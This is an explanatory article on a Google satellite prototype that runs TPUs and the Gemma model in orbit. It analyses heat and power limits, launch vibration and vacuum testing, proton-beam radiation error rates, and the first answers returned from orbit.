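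The mass of 20 kilograms is a guess. Ten kilograms would warm by 67 degrees, and 40 kilograms by 17. Only metal with a good thermal connection to the chip can absorb much of the heat, so most of the satellite's structure may contribute little. Some spacecraft store heat in a wax that melts at a chosen temperature. About 3 kilograms of a typical paraffin could absorb the 600 kilojoules while staying near its melting point, but there is no sign that the prototype carries any.

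To be ready for another run in the next orbit, the satellite has to shed the 600 kilojoules of stored heat in the roughly 76 minutes after the TPU turns off. That takes an average of 130 watts on top of the heat from the bus, which two-thirds of a square meter of radiator could handle at around 300 K. One would therefore expect a satellite this size with a modest radiator to run the TPU for about 20 minutes and then cool for more than an hour.

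Li and colleagues observed this kind of limit in orbit. The BUPT-1 satellite carried two small AI accelerators that shed their heat through a shared aluminum surface with a 30 °C limit. The surface took about nine hours to reach that temperature with one accelerator at full load, but only about 40 minutes with both running. The operating system stopped the first task after about 50 minutes, and the satellite switched off the second accelerator after about 110 minutes.

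Doubling the number of accelerators shortened the time to the limit about 13-fold, probably because one accelerator produced only slightly more heat than the surface could shed, so nearly all the heat from the second was surplus. The prototype's chips are far more powerful, and even one probably produces more heat than the radiator can shed. In the example above, a second TPU would raise the surplus from 500 to 885 watts, and the aluminum would warm by the same 33 degrees in about 11 minutes. The heat wouldn't prevent Google from running both chips together, but there would be little benefit, since two chips running for 11 minutes do about as much work as one running for 20.

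A chip can overheat while the rest of the satellite stays cool. In another of the Chinese group's experiments, running a small model that handles images and text heated the device from 45 °C to its shutdown threshold of 55 °C in 48 seconds. A TPU producing 350 watts would warm a one-kilogram block of aluminum by 33 °C in less than 90 seconds. If the prototype's TPU runs at anything near that power for 15 or 20 minutes, its heat must be reaching a much larger mass or the radiator, which is the purpose of the heat pipes.

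### Why the radiators are heavy

Beals says the radiators are among the satellite's heaviest components, but radiator weight per square meter varies widely between published designs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* assumes 5 kilograms per square meter. The pumped-water design in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* sheds about 2 kilowatts with a 2-by-3-meter radiator weighing about 5 kilograms, or less than 1 kilogram per square meter. That design is preliminary and has not flown.

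A 1.8-square-meter radiator, the size needed to run one TPU continuously at 320 K, would weigh 9 kilograms at 5 kilograms per square meter. That is slightly more than the roughly 7-kilogram battery estimated earlier. A radiator sized for short runs would weigh about 2 kilograms, which is hard to reconcile with Beals's remark. The prototype's radiators may be larger than short runs require, or Google may have built them from thick metal. The extra metal would have some use, because it also stores heat during a run.

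Launching nine kilograms would cost about $32,000 at the $3,600 per kilogram that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use as the current price, and $1,800 at the $200 per kilogram they hope for by the mid-2030s. This hardly matters for a single experimental satellite. But *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* estimates that a system with a megawatt of computing hardware would need about 2,500 square meters of radiator weighing 12.5 tonnes. Launching the radiators alone would cost $45 million at the current price and $2.5 million at the lower one.

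One way to save this weight is to use the solar panels as radiators too. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the panels, so that each chip's heat leaves through the panel around it. A rough calculation suggests the temperatures would be tolerable. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight and radiates from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 58 °C, not counting heat from the Earth. The chips would run somewhat hotter than the panel. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also expect large-scale designs to eventually combine power, computing and cooling, but the prototype has separate radiators.

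### Which limit ends a run

Based on these estimates, heat is more likely than a lack of electricity to be the reason a run ends after 15 to 20 minutes. If the panels deliver close to 1,000 watts in sunlight, the satellite has enough electricity to run one TPU for several times that long. But with a modest radiator and some tens of kilograms of metal, heat would limit a run to about the reported length. The masses and radiator areas used here are guesses, so the calculation shows only that the heat explanation is plausible.

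If each chip draws about 350 watts, a power limit explains running one TPU at a time better than heat does. Both reports could then be partly right, and TechCrunch may have combined two limits in one sentence, a power limit on the number of chips and a heat limit on the length of a run. Power could still explain both limits if the panels average less than half their maximum output, or if Google runs the model at night on a small battery.

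The most useful undisclosed figure is the TPU's temperature at the end of a run. If the chip is close to its maximum temperature, heat is the limit. If it is well below that and the battery is near its lowest permitted charge, power is the limit. Google should also have comparable temperatures from testing the satellite in a thermal vacuum chamber before launch.

The time between runs would be a weaker clue, but outsiders might learn it sooner. Full sunlight could recharge the battery in about 20 minutes after a night run, while the metal in the example takes more than an hour to cool. A consistent wait of an hour or more would therefore suggest that the satellite needed the time to cool, unless Google was only waiting for it to pass over a ground station.

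## Vibration and vacuum tests before launch

Before launch, the project's team shook the prototype to imitate a rocket's vibration and tested it in a thermal vacuum chamber, which removes the air and controls the temperature. Few details of either test are public. Rojas describes the shaking, citing Google's September post, and NPR ran a Google photograph of the chamber test with a one-sentence caption. Neither source gives the strength of the vibration, the chamber's temperatures, the length of the tests or the condition of the TPUs afterwards. Beals gave more detail about Google's radiation tests in November 2025, naming the chip and the energy of the proton beam.

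SpaceX's published rules for small satellites fill part of the gap, because they show what a customer has to test before a rideshare launch.

### Ten minutes on a rocket

According to Rojas, the trip to low orbit takes about 10 minutes and subjects the satellite to intense vibration and "sustained acceleration loads" of up to 10 g, or ten times the force of gravity. The 10 g must be a peak, because reaching the orbital speed of about 7.6 kilometers per second in 10 minutes takes an average acceleration of only about 1.3 g.

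Google's figure probably includes some vibration as well as the steady push of the engines. SpaceX's *Rideshare Payload User's Guide* (2022) lists "load factors" that combine the two. In its example, a 260-kilogram satellite has to withstand 11 g sideways and 2.5 g along its own axis at the same time, which is close to Google's figure. The comparison is approximate because the load factors vary with mass and the prototype's mass is unknown. SpaceX may also have changed its rules between 2022 and the launch.

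The strongest vibration usually comes in the first minute or two, from engine noise at liftoff and then from turbulent air as the rocket passes the speed of sound. SpaceX predicts a sound level of about 139 decibels around the satellites. Later, the nose cone splits open and neighboring satellites separate, sending shocks through the structure. These shocks last only milliseconds but can accelerate small, stiff parts at up to 1,000 g.

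### Which parts of a server can break

A data-center server normally stays in a rack, so its designers have little reason to prepare it for such forces. Heavy parts are a concern because at 50 g, a one-kilogram heat sink pulls on its screws with the weight of 50 kilograms. Even if the screws hold, the heat sink can shift and lose contact with the chip. The prototype's heat pipes can also shift, and a small gap between pipe and chip would make the TPU run hotter.

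A large chip sits on a grid of tiny solder balls that connect it to the circuit board. When the board bends, the stiff chip package doesn't bend with it, so the solder stretches, most of all at the corners. Repeated bending can crack a joint, and the crack may open only when the board warms up, which makes the fault hard to find.

Google's data-center TPUs also use stacked memory, which consists of thin layers of silicon joined by thousands of microscopic connections. A stack weighs a fraction of a gram, so even at 100 times Earth's gravity, the load on it equals the weight of less than 20 grams. A bigger danger is that the base it shares with the processor will bend. In the host computer, memory modules and cables can work loose from their sockets unless engineers clamp or glue them.

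### How resonance multiplies a load

Rojas reports that individual components, such as the TPUs, can experience 50 to 100 g during launch, but gives this as a general range rather than a measurement from the shaker test. The range exceeds the load on the whole satellite because of resonance.

A circuit board fixed at its edges behaves like a weight on a spring. It has a natural frequency, f₀, at which it swings most easily. If its mounting shakes steadily at a frequency f, the acceleration at the middle of the board is that of the mounting multiplied by

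T = √[(1 + (r/Q)²) / ((1 − r²)² + (r/Q)²)]

Here r is f divided by f₀, and Q is higher when friction damps the motion less. When f equals f₀, T is almost exactly Q. SpaceX requires satellites to have a Q between 10 and 50.

SpaceX predicts sideways vibration of 1.5 g at frequencies up to 100 hertz for satellites on its standard mounting plate. If a board had a natural frequency of 80 hertz and a Q of 20, this vibration at 80 hertz would shake the middle of the board at 30 g, moving it about 1.2 millimeters each way. The motion would reach 96 percent of its full strength within 20 swings, or a quarter of a second. At 40 hertz, the middle of the board would shake at only 2 g.

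A real launch contains many frequencies at once. SpaceX describes this random vibration by its density, W, which shows how the vibration's power is spread across frequencies from 20 to 2,000 hertz. Engineers estimate a part's response with Miles' equation:

g_rms = √(π/2 × f₀ × Q × W)

The result is a root-mean-square average, and engineers usually take the peaks to be three times as high. SpaceX's density is 0.015 g² per hertz between 50 and 700 hertz. A part with a natural frequency of 500 hertz and a Q of 20 would average about 15 g and peak at about 46 g. A part with the same Q and a natural frequency of 850 hertz, where the density is twice as high, would peak at about 85 g. Google's range of 50 to 100 g is therefore plausible for small, stiff parts on this rocket.

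These estimates assume that the vibration reaches the part's mounting unchanged, but the satellite's structure has its own resonances. If a panel and the board attached to it have the same natural frequency, the panel amplifies the vibration and the board amplifies it again. Designers try to keep the two frequencies at least a factor of two apart, because a board with twice the natural frequency of its panel moves only about a third more than the panel does.

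SpaceX refuses satellites with any natural frequency below 40 hertz, and its *Falcon User's Guide* advises keeping smaller structures above 35 hertz so that they don't interact with the rocket's movements. The guide also notes that the actual loads depend on both the rocket and its payload, so engineers calculate them by combining models of the two.

### What the shaker test had to prove

In a shaker test, engineers bolt the satellite to a plate that an electric motor drives back and forth, shaking it along one axis at a time. Rojas reports that the team shook the prototype along all three axes at frequencies typical of a rocket launch. Three-axis testing is standard practice. *Integration and Testing*, from LASP, a space laboratory at the University of Colorado, describes a three-axis test of the small CUTE space telescope at levels estimated for its Atlas V rocket.

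SpaceX's guide gives customers two ways to pass the vibration test. They can shake a spare satellite at four times the predicted density for two minutes per axis, then shake the flight satellite at the predicted density for one minute per axis. Or they can shake only the flight satellite, at twice the predicted density for one minute per axis. The second option makes more sense for a single prototype, but the team's choice is not public. The table shows the levels for the second option.

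| Test | SpaceX's rule in 2022 | Level for the flight satellite | What is public about the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static load | Required | 1.25 times the expected load | No test level |
| Random vibration | Required | Twice the predicted density, 1 minute per axis | Shaken along three axes; no level or duration |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | Required, by test or analysis | Safety margin of 6 decibels if tested | Nothing |
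| Single-frequency vibration | Advised | 1.25 times the predicted level | Nothing specific |
| Sound | Advised | 3 decibels above the prediction, 1 minute | Nothing |
| Shock | Advised | 3 decibels above the prediction, twice per axis | Nothing |
| Thermal vacuum and temperature cycling | Advised | 20 cycles, from −29 °C or colder to 66 °C or hotter | Chamber test took place; no temperatures or duration |

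The required tests are meant to protect the rocket and the other customers' satellites. After the vibration test, SpaceX asks for proof that the circuits that detect separation still work, because a satellite that switched itself on during ascent could endanger the mission. It doesn't ask for proof that the payload works, so a satellite with four failed TPUs could pass, provided nothing had broken or come loose.

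Meeting SpaceX's rules is therefore little evidence that the chips still work. To check that, Google would have had to run the TPUs before and after the vibration test and compare the results. It almost certainly did, since the purpose of the mission is to test the chips. Engineers also commonly apply a gentle vibration before and after the main test to see whether a natural frequency has shifted, which can mean that a screw has loosened or a part has cracked.

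Vibration tests that are too harsh can break the hardware, while tests that are too gentle can leave it to break during launch, according to a warning quoted in a NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory account of tests on a model of a lunar spacecraft. The risk is greater when the satellite being tested is also the one that will fly, because the test uses up some of the life of its solder joints.

The launch has since provided better evidence. The answer from orbit that Beals announced on 30 October shows that at least one TPU survived, along with enough of its host computer and memory to run a model. It doesn't show how close the parts came to breaking, or whether the other three TPUs are intact.

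### Inside the vacuum chamber

A thermal vacuum chamber reproduces the conditions that make cooling hard in orbit. Pumps remove the air, which takes about an hour in the chamber described in Southwest Research Institute's *SwRI adds 12-foot thermal vacuum chamber to Space Systems Integration Facility*. In many chambers, liquid nitrogen chills the walls while heaters or lamps simulate heat from the Sun and the Earth.

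Testing the prototype's cooling in an ordinary room would give misleading results, because the air would remove heat and the warm walls would add it. If a radiator is 30 °C warmer than the room, the air carries away very roughly 100 to 150 watts from each square meter, which won't happen in orbit. But the walls of a room at 20 °C also send more than 400 watts of infrared light toward each square meter of radiator. Chamber walls at −180 °C send only about 4 watts, which is much closer to what a radiator receives from empty space.

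Engineers would normally check the heat pipes and radiators by running a TPU in the chamber and recording temperatures from the chip to the radiator. A large temperature difference between the chip and the pipe would point to poor contact, and a sudden rise at the pipe's hot end would suggest the pipe had run short of liquid. They would then compare the readings with a computer model of the satellite. They would also chill the satellite and check that it starts from cold. The accounts of Google's test don't say whether a TPU was running or what the sensors recorded.

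The 15-minute limit that NPR reported may come from this work. It predates any run in orbit, so it must have come from ground tests, calculations or both.

SpaceX recommends but does not require a thermal vacuum test, so the team ran one mainly for the mission's own benefit. SpaceX's guide allows customers to do some of the temperature cycles in air but recommends at least four in a vacuum. Such testing is common even for short missions. NASA JPL's *NASA’s SunRISE SmallSats Ace Tests, Moving Closer to Launch* describes thermal vacuum, electromagnetic and vibration tests on six satellites the size of toaster ovens, whose planned main mission, like the prototype's, is one year. *SDL Simulates Turbulent Ride to Space for NASA Heliophysics Mission* (2026), from the satellites' builder, Space Dynamics Laboratory, stresses that all six must work together to make their measurements. The prototype,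 by contrast, could keep operating if it lost a TPU.

### Gravity, sunlight and a year of wear

A vacuum chamber removes the air but not gravity, which affects how liquid flows in a heat pipe. If the hot end is at the bottom, gravity helps the liquid return to the chip, and the pipe performs better than it will in orbit. If the hot end is at the top, the pipe's lining has to lift the liquid. A lining with pores 50 micrometers in radius can lift water at most about 28 centimeters. Many spacecraft pipes use ammonia in open grooves, which can lift it only about a centimeter.

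Engineers therefore try to keep heat pipes level during tests. This is easy with one straight pipe but harder with a satellite the size of a refrigerator if its pipes run in several directions. A pipe that fails in the chamber might still work in orbit, and one that passes with its hot end down might carry less heat in orbit than it did in the test.

Sunlight is also difficult to reproduce. In its likely mid-morning orbit, the satellite moves between sunlight and shadow on every lap, while the Earth warms whichever side faces it. Chamber walls can't change temperature that quickly, so engineers often use heaters to supply the heat they have calculated for each surface. If they have misjudged how much sunlight a radiator will receive, the heaters will supply the wrong amount of heat and the test won't reveal the error.

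Ultraviolet light gradually darkens many white paints, which makes them absorb more sunlight. If the share of sunlight that a radiator absorbs rises from 20 to 30 percent, it takes in about 140 watts more per square meter when it faces the Sun and has less capacity to cool the TPU.

Repeated heating and cooling also wears out solder, because the chip and the board expand by different amounts. The prototype will pass from sunlight to shadow about 5,500 times a year, far more than the 20 test cycles SpaceX advises. But each test cycle does more damage because it covers a wider temperature range. As a rule of thumb, the damage grows with the square of the temperature swing.

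SpaceX's recommended range spans 95 °C, while the earlier estimate was that a 20-minute TPU run would raise the temperature by 33 °C. By this rule, one test cycle does as much damage as about eight runs, and all 20 cycles do as much as about 170. The chip's joints would accumulate that much wear in about 11 days if Google ran a TPU on every orbit, or in more than five months at one run a day.

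## Radiation: the proton-beam tests and what they predict for this satellite

Google has documented its radiation tests better than the rest of its ground testing. Its researchers put a Trillium, the type of TPU most likely to be on the satellite, in a proton beam and counted the errors. Their results imply that a TPU running nonstop in orbit would produce about nine undetected wrong results a year. The prototype runs its TPUs only in short bursts, so about two is a better estimate for its one-year mission. The number could be much lower if Google doesn't run a TPU on every orbit.

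### What radiation does to a chip

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks RadiaBeam Technologies for ways to test radiation-hardened 3DHI next-generation electronics* lists three natural sources of harmful radiation: cosmic rays from outside the solar system, bursts of particles from the Sun, and particles trapped by a planet's magnetic field. In a low sun-synchronous orbit, thick shielding stops most of this radiation, and what still gets through is mainly fast protons and cosmic rays.

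Some of the damage builds up slowly. The total ionizing dose is the radiation energy a chip has absorbed over its life, measured in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram of silicon. Passing particles knock electrons loose in the chip's insulating layers, and some of the resulting charge stays trapped there. As this charge builds up, transistors start to leak current or switch at the wrong voltage.

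A single-event effect, by contrast, is an instant fault caused by one particle. The particle leaves a trail of loose charge in the silicon, and if enough charge collects in a memory cell, a 0 can turn into a 1. If the particle upsets a control circuit instead, the chip may hang until someone restarts it, a fault engineers call a functional interrupt.

*Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on an accelerator for satellites, says that each bit in a newer chip is less vulnerable to radiation, but AI accelerators have so many bits and processing elements that their overall error rate rises. It cites about 4.7 bit flips per billion bits per day for one type of memory in a much higher orbit than this satellite's. At that rate, 100 megabytes would have nearly four flips a day.

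Error-correcting memory repairs most such flips. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single wrong bit. If two bits in the same group are wrong, the computer can detect the error but not correct it, and usually has to stop the program. A TPU keeps the model's parameters in error-correcting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory next to the processor.

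Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no check detects. It can happen even when all the memory has error correction, because the check bits protect stored data but not the arithmetic. If a particle disturbs a multiplication, the chip stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it.

### A server in the beam

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules out radiation-hardened chips for AI in orbit because they are expensive, slower than standard data-center chips and several manufacturing generations behind them. Google therefore needed to know how radiation would affect a standard one.

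Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a Trillium and its AMD host server at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis, which regularly tests electronics for space. A cyclotron accelerated protons along a spiral path to 67 million electronvolts (MeV). The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and its HBM stacks evenly.

The researchers left the heat sinks on so that the chip could run at full power. The main heat sink would have blocked the beam from above, so they irradiated the chip from below, through about a millimeter of aluminum chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. They modified the smaller heat sink to keep the exposure even and used radiation-sensitive film to confirm that most of the protons got through. The protons lost some energy in these layers, so they struck the chip at a range of energies below 67 MeV.

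The dose rate ranged from about 2 to 1,000 rad per minute. The researchers expect a TPU in orbit to absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The weakest beam would deliver that five-year dose in a little over six hours, and the strongest in 45 seconds.

During the exposure, the team ran three kinds of tests. Memory tests wrote patterns to the HBM and read them back, logging errors without stopping. Compute tests exercised the arithmetic units while using little HBM. Transformer tests ran a complete machine-learning workload on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as Gemma. The compute and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, which showed how much radiation it took to cause one.

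### What failed, and at what dose

The HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, and its tests began to show irregularities after 2 krad (2,000 rad), nearly three times the five-year requirement. All the other tests kept working up to 15 krad, the highest dose the team gave a single chip, and accumulated dose caused no permanent failure. At 150 rad a year, a chip in orbit would take 13 years to reach 2 krad and 100 years to reach 15 krad.

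Single-event effects appeared at much lower doses. The table gives the dose per event in the beam and the expected events per year at 150 rad a year. The last column assumes one 20-minute run in every 95-minute orbit, with the host on only during runs.

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected per year, running nonstop | Expected per year, 20 minutes per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption in the TPU | 14.4–20 rad, typically 17 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
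| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Host interruption, processor | 450 rad | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Host interruption, memory | 400 rad | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The researchers traced the silent errors mainly to the processor's logic and on-chip memory, because results were sometimes wrong even when the HBM had reported no uncorrectable error. The host computer was far more likely to crash than the TPU, so a radiation-related crash on the satellite would most likely occur in the host.

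Physicists express such rates as a cross-section, the area of an imaginary target that produces an error whenever a particle hits it:

σ = N / Φ

Here N is the number of errors and Φ is the number of protons that crossed each square centimeter. In Google's beam, one rad corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimeter, so it took about 134 million protons per square centimeter to cause one silent corruption. That makes the cross-section about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimeters, or 0.75 square micrometers, which means the entire chip behaved as if it had a single weak spot of that area.

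The HBM rate is more precise than the TPU crash rate. It is an average over 203 events, so its random counting error is only about 7 percent. Google didn't publish a count of TPU crashes, but at one per 5 krad, even the chip that received 15 krad would have crashed only about three times.

### One wrong answer in 3 million

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that radiation would corrupt roughly one in 3 million inferences. A TPU that receives 150 rad a year, with one silent corruption per 17 rad, would have 8.8 corruptions a year, or one every 3.6 million seconds. The researchers assume one inference per second, which makes the rate one in 3.6 million inferences. For the workload most prone to corruption, with one per 14.4 rad, the rate is one in 3 million.

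The longer an answer takes to generate, the more likely it is to contain a radiation-induced error. About one in 180,000 answers will contain one if each takes 20 seconds, and about one in 60,000 if each takes a minute. Even the higher rate is negligible compared with how often language models make mistakes on hardware that works properly.

Many corruptions would also go unnoticed by the person reading the answer. TPUs often store numbers in a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. If a particle flips the lowest fraction bit of 0.5, the number becomes 0.504, which will rarely change a word of the answer, but if it flips the highest exponent bit, the number becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸.

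A number that large can distort everything computed from it. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how bit flips can produce infinities or invalid values that spread through a model's layers, causing incoherent text, drifting meaning or abrupt failure. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also states that one flipped bit can change a model's final answer. A language model generates one word or word fragment at a time, each based on the text before it, so an early error can also affect the rest of the answer.

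Google's error rate for its transformer workload may not apply exactly to Gemma. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports experiments that inserted errors into running models to examine how vulnerability varies with model architecture, model size and task difficulty.

### Errors that outlast an answer

The estimate of one in 3 million assumes that each corruption spoils one inference, but independent tests show that a single fault can spoil many. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues ran a small image classifier on a programmable chip in a beam of 20 to 58 MeV protons. In one batch of 100 images, the classifier labelled the first 61 correctly and the remaining 39 as "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird.

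The usual monitoring didn't catch the fault. Answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the operating system logged no related error, and the sampled power readings were normal. The team detected the errors by comparing each answer with the correct one. The errors stopped only because the experiment reloaded the chip's configuration and the model after every batch.

In *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) report the same thing on a different chip, an 8-watt commercial AI accelerator they tested for NASA. Most data errors disappeared by the next inference, probably because the chip fetched fresh data from memory outside the beam. But in some cases the model kept misidentifying objects until the team reset the system.

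Google's transformer test couldn't measure how long a fault lasts, because it stopped at the first significant error. On the prototype, a 20-minute run at one answer per second would produce 1,200 answers, and a persistent fault halfway through could spoil the last 600. Switching the TPU off and reloading the model before the next run should clear most such faults, so short runs limit how many answers a fault can spoil.

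Memon and colleagues' results also provide a rough check on Google's rates. Their system stopped working about once for every 2.8 billion protons per square centimeter in the wider of two beams. Google's host failed about once per 3.2 to 3.6 billion, depending on the part, which is close for such different computers. The small accelerator gave silent wrong answers about once per 6 billion protons per square centimeter, far less often than the TPU, which gave one per 134 million. A difference in that direction is unsurprising, since a TPU has far more circuitry for protons to hit.

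### Why training is more vulnerable

A model starts from the same stored parameters each time it answers a question, so an error in one answer normally doesn't affect the next, and the operator can ask again. But training changes the parameters at every step, and each step builds on the one before. A corrupted number that enters an update becomes part of the model, and further training may or may not undo the harm.

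Training also uses many chips that constantly exchange results, so an error in one can reach all the others. At 8.8 silent corruptions per chip per year, a job on 1,000 TPUs would have about one an hour. It would also have about nine uncorrectable HBM errors a day, each of which could force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. If the same 1,000 chips were answering separate questions, they would have as many faults, but most would affect only one user.

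Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the error rate probably acceptable for inference, but write that its effect on training needs further study. The prototype won't provide much evidence about training, because it runs an already trained model on one TPU at a time.

### What the beam test left out

The team used only protons, but cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei such as iron. A fast proton usually deposits too little charge to flip a bit directly, so it causes flips mainly by hitting an atomic nucleus in the chip. A heavy nucleus leaves a dense trail of charge wherever it passes. Xenon ions, the heaviest in Roffe and colleagues' test, deposited about 5,000 times as much energy per micrometer of silicon as Google's protons.

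Heavy ions can also cause latch-up, a short circuit that can destroy the chip unless its power is cut quickly. Roffe and colleagues saw neither latch-up nor permanent damage, which is encouraging for commercial AI chips in general. But vulnerability to latch-up depends on a chip's design and manufacturing, so their result is only weak evidence about a TPU. Proton tests can reveal some latch-up problems but can't rule out those that only heavier particles trigger.

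Google had a practical reason to use protons instead of heavy ions. The heavy ions available at most laboratories stop within a fraction of a millimeter of silicon. To test their chip with them, Roffe and colleagues had to open its package and thin the silicon to 0.1 millimeters. Doing this to a Trillium while keeping it cool at full power would be difficult, especially with its HBM stacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has hired a company to develop beams that penetrate stacked chips more deeply. The G-RADNEXT Workshop's *Session Program* (2025) lists a talk on testing a shielded Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI computer, with both protons and heavy ions.

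Natural particles can also have much more energy than those in the beam. UC Davis' *Shields Up! Cosmic Rays a Challenge for Deep Space Travel* describes cosmic rays with energies of up to a billion electronvolts, about 15 times Google's beam energy, and some have even more. Shielding a satellite against them is impractical.

For the prototype, however, protons are probably the right particles to test first. Roffe and colleagues used their heavy-ion data to predict that their accelerator would have fewer than one functional interrupt in seven years in an 800-kilometer near-polar orbit, with protons causing almost all of them. The predicted contribution from heavy ions is suspiciously small. It is about 4,000 times lower than their prediction for a shorter mission in geostationary orbit, although the Earth's magnetic field gives a polar orbit only modest protection. Even if the heavy-ion contribution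 were 1,000 times larger, protons would still cause most of the interrupts.

The expected dose of 150 rad a year is also an assumption. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculated it with standard software for an orbit like the one they plan, behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum. The beam test can only show how the chip responds to a given dose, although *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes the figure as something Google observed in that test.

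Enclosing a box of 40 by 40 by 20 centimeters in 10 millimeters of aluminum would take about 17 kilograms, which is a lot for a small satellite, although radiators, batteries and other equipment would provide part of the shielding. Google hasn't disclosed how much shielding the prototype has. With thinner shielding, the lifetime dose would probably rise faster than the number of errors, because the extra radiation would include many electrons, which add to the dose but rarely flip bits.

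The beam also delivered years of exposure in minutes or hours. Some trapped charge leaks away over weeks or months, so a fast test can exaggerate the damage from accumulated dose. But some kinds of transistor degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly.

Only one chip received 15 krad, and TPUs from another production batch could behave differently. The published rates also leave out the storage drives and power converters, which are exposed to radiation in orbit too. In Memon and colleagues' experiment, all nine faults occurred with a wider beam that also covered the memory and surrounding board, rather than with a beam aimed mainly at the chip. But the two beams also differed in dose and run order, so the team couldn't tell whether the surrounding parts caused the faults.

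Finally, a beam test measures how often errors occur, but it often can't show where they begin. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) argues that beam tests alone may not tell designers which parts to protect, and uses simulated faults to trace errors through an accelerator. It also cites earlier work that judged Google's much smaller Edge TPU suitable only for short missions in low orbit, which would include the prototype's planned one-year mission.

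### What a year in orbit can measure

Stanciuc reports that Google will next test how heat and radiation in orbit affect the TPUs. The expected number of errors depends mostly on how long the chips are on, because a chip that is off has no calculation to corrupt. A TPU that runs for 20 minutes of each 95-minute orbit is on 21 percent of the time, so it would absorb about 32 of the year's 150 rad while running. At one silent corruption per 17 rad, that gives an average of 1.9 a year.

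If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−λ)

where λ is the expected number. For λ = 1.9, the chance is about 15 percent. The prototype could therefore finish its year without a single silent corruption even if Google's ground tests were exactly right.

Google hasn't said how often it runs the TPUs, and the chips could easily sit idle for many orbits. The table shows how much this matters.

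| Use of the TPUs over one year | Dose while running | Expected silent corruptions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop | 150 rad | 8.8 | Below 0.1% |
| 20 minutes every orbit | 32 rad | 1.9 | 15% |
| 15 minutes every orbit | 24 rad | 1.4 | 25% |
| 20 minutes once a day | 2 rad | 0.12 | 89% |

The number of silent corruptions also depends on when the TPUs run. The inner radiation belt dips closest to the Earth over the South Atlantic, where satellites in low orbit receive most of their trapped protons. The prototype crosses this region on several orbits each day. If 90 percent of the dose arrived during these crossings, Google could expect about eight silent corruptions a year from a TPU that ran through all of them, and might see none if it avoided running the TPU there.

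To count silent errors, Google has to compare the satellite's results with correct ones. It could give the satellite a fixed question, turn off the random choices a language model normally makes, and run the same question on an identical chip on the ground. Comparing the model's internal scores would catch more errors than comparing the text, since a small numerical error may not change any words. Google could also repeat a suspicious calculation on another of the four TPUs.

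Even if checking caught every error, a count of two would give only a rough estimate of the error rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anywhere from one error per 130 rad to one per 4.4 rad. For a count of zero, Memon and colleagues use a standard formula that sets the upper limit at three events divided by the exposure, which here means one error per 10.5 rad. That limit is above the predicted rate of one per 17 rad, so a year without errors wouldn't show that the TPU did better in orbit than in the beam. To measure the rate to within about 20 percent, Google would need about 25 errors, which would take 13 years at 1.9 a year.

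Corrected memory errors would be more common, but the HBM's firmware reports single-bit corrections only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets and Google can't change. The researchers therefore couldn't count them in the beam tests, and the same limit would apply in orbit if the satellite carries the same memory. The host's logs may be more useful, because servers normally record the errors that their main memory corrects.

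A year is long enough to expose a serious mistake in the prediction. If the true error rate were ten times higher, Google would see about 19 silent corruptions instead of two. Five or more would be suspicious, since there is only about a 4 percent chance of seeing that many if the predicted rate is correct. Google would then have to find out whether the satellite had received more radiation than expected or the chips were more sensitive than they had been in the beam tests.

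The mission barely tests the effects of accumulated dose. All four TPUs absorb radiation whether they are on or off, but the 150 rad expected in a year is only 7.5 percent of the dose at which the HBM first showed irregularities. A dosimeter next to the chips could show whether the memory had reached that dose.

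## Running Gemma in orbit: the one-year plan and the first answers

Gemma 4, the language model on board the prototype, answered its first prompt in the last week of October 2026, about four weeks after launch. Google's team asked it for a haiku about space and received three lines of text. This shows that at least one TPU can run a language model in orbit. Google does not yet know whether the chips can do so reliably for a year under heat and radiation.

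### From launch to the first answer

The Falcon 9 lifted off from Vandenberg at 18:32 Greenwich time on 1 October, carrying the satellite on the Transporter-18 rideshare mission. At 23:30, Beals announced that the satellite was in orbit. According to Xinhua's summary of the announcement, the team had already contacted it, so first contact came within five hours of launch, or about three orbits.

The satellite then went through commissioning, in which operators check a new satellite's systems one by one, usually starting with power, pointing and radio and switching on the payload last. Stanciuc reports that the checks took about three weeks. The fullest account is Times of Oman's *Google's ‘Project Suncatcher’ achieves first successful AI response from space* (2026), an agency report that draws on Google's post of 30 October. It describes the team powering up the "host and TPU trays" and running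 early machine-learning tests.

In a data center, a tray is a shallow metal drawer of circuit boards that slides into a rack. The word suggests that Google flew hardware close to its data-center design, with the host computer and the TPUs in separate units, though it may only be a convenient name for a part Google rebuilt for the satellite.

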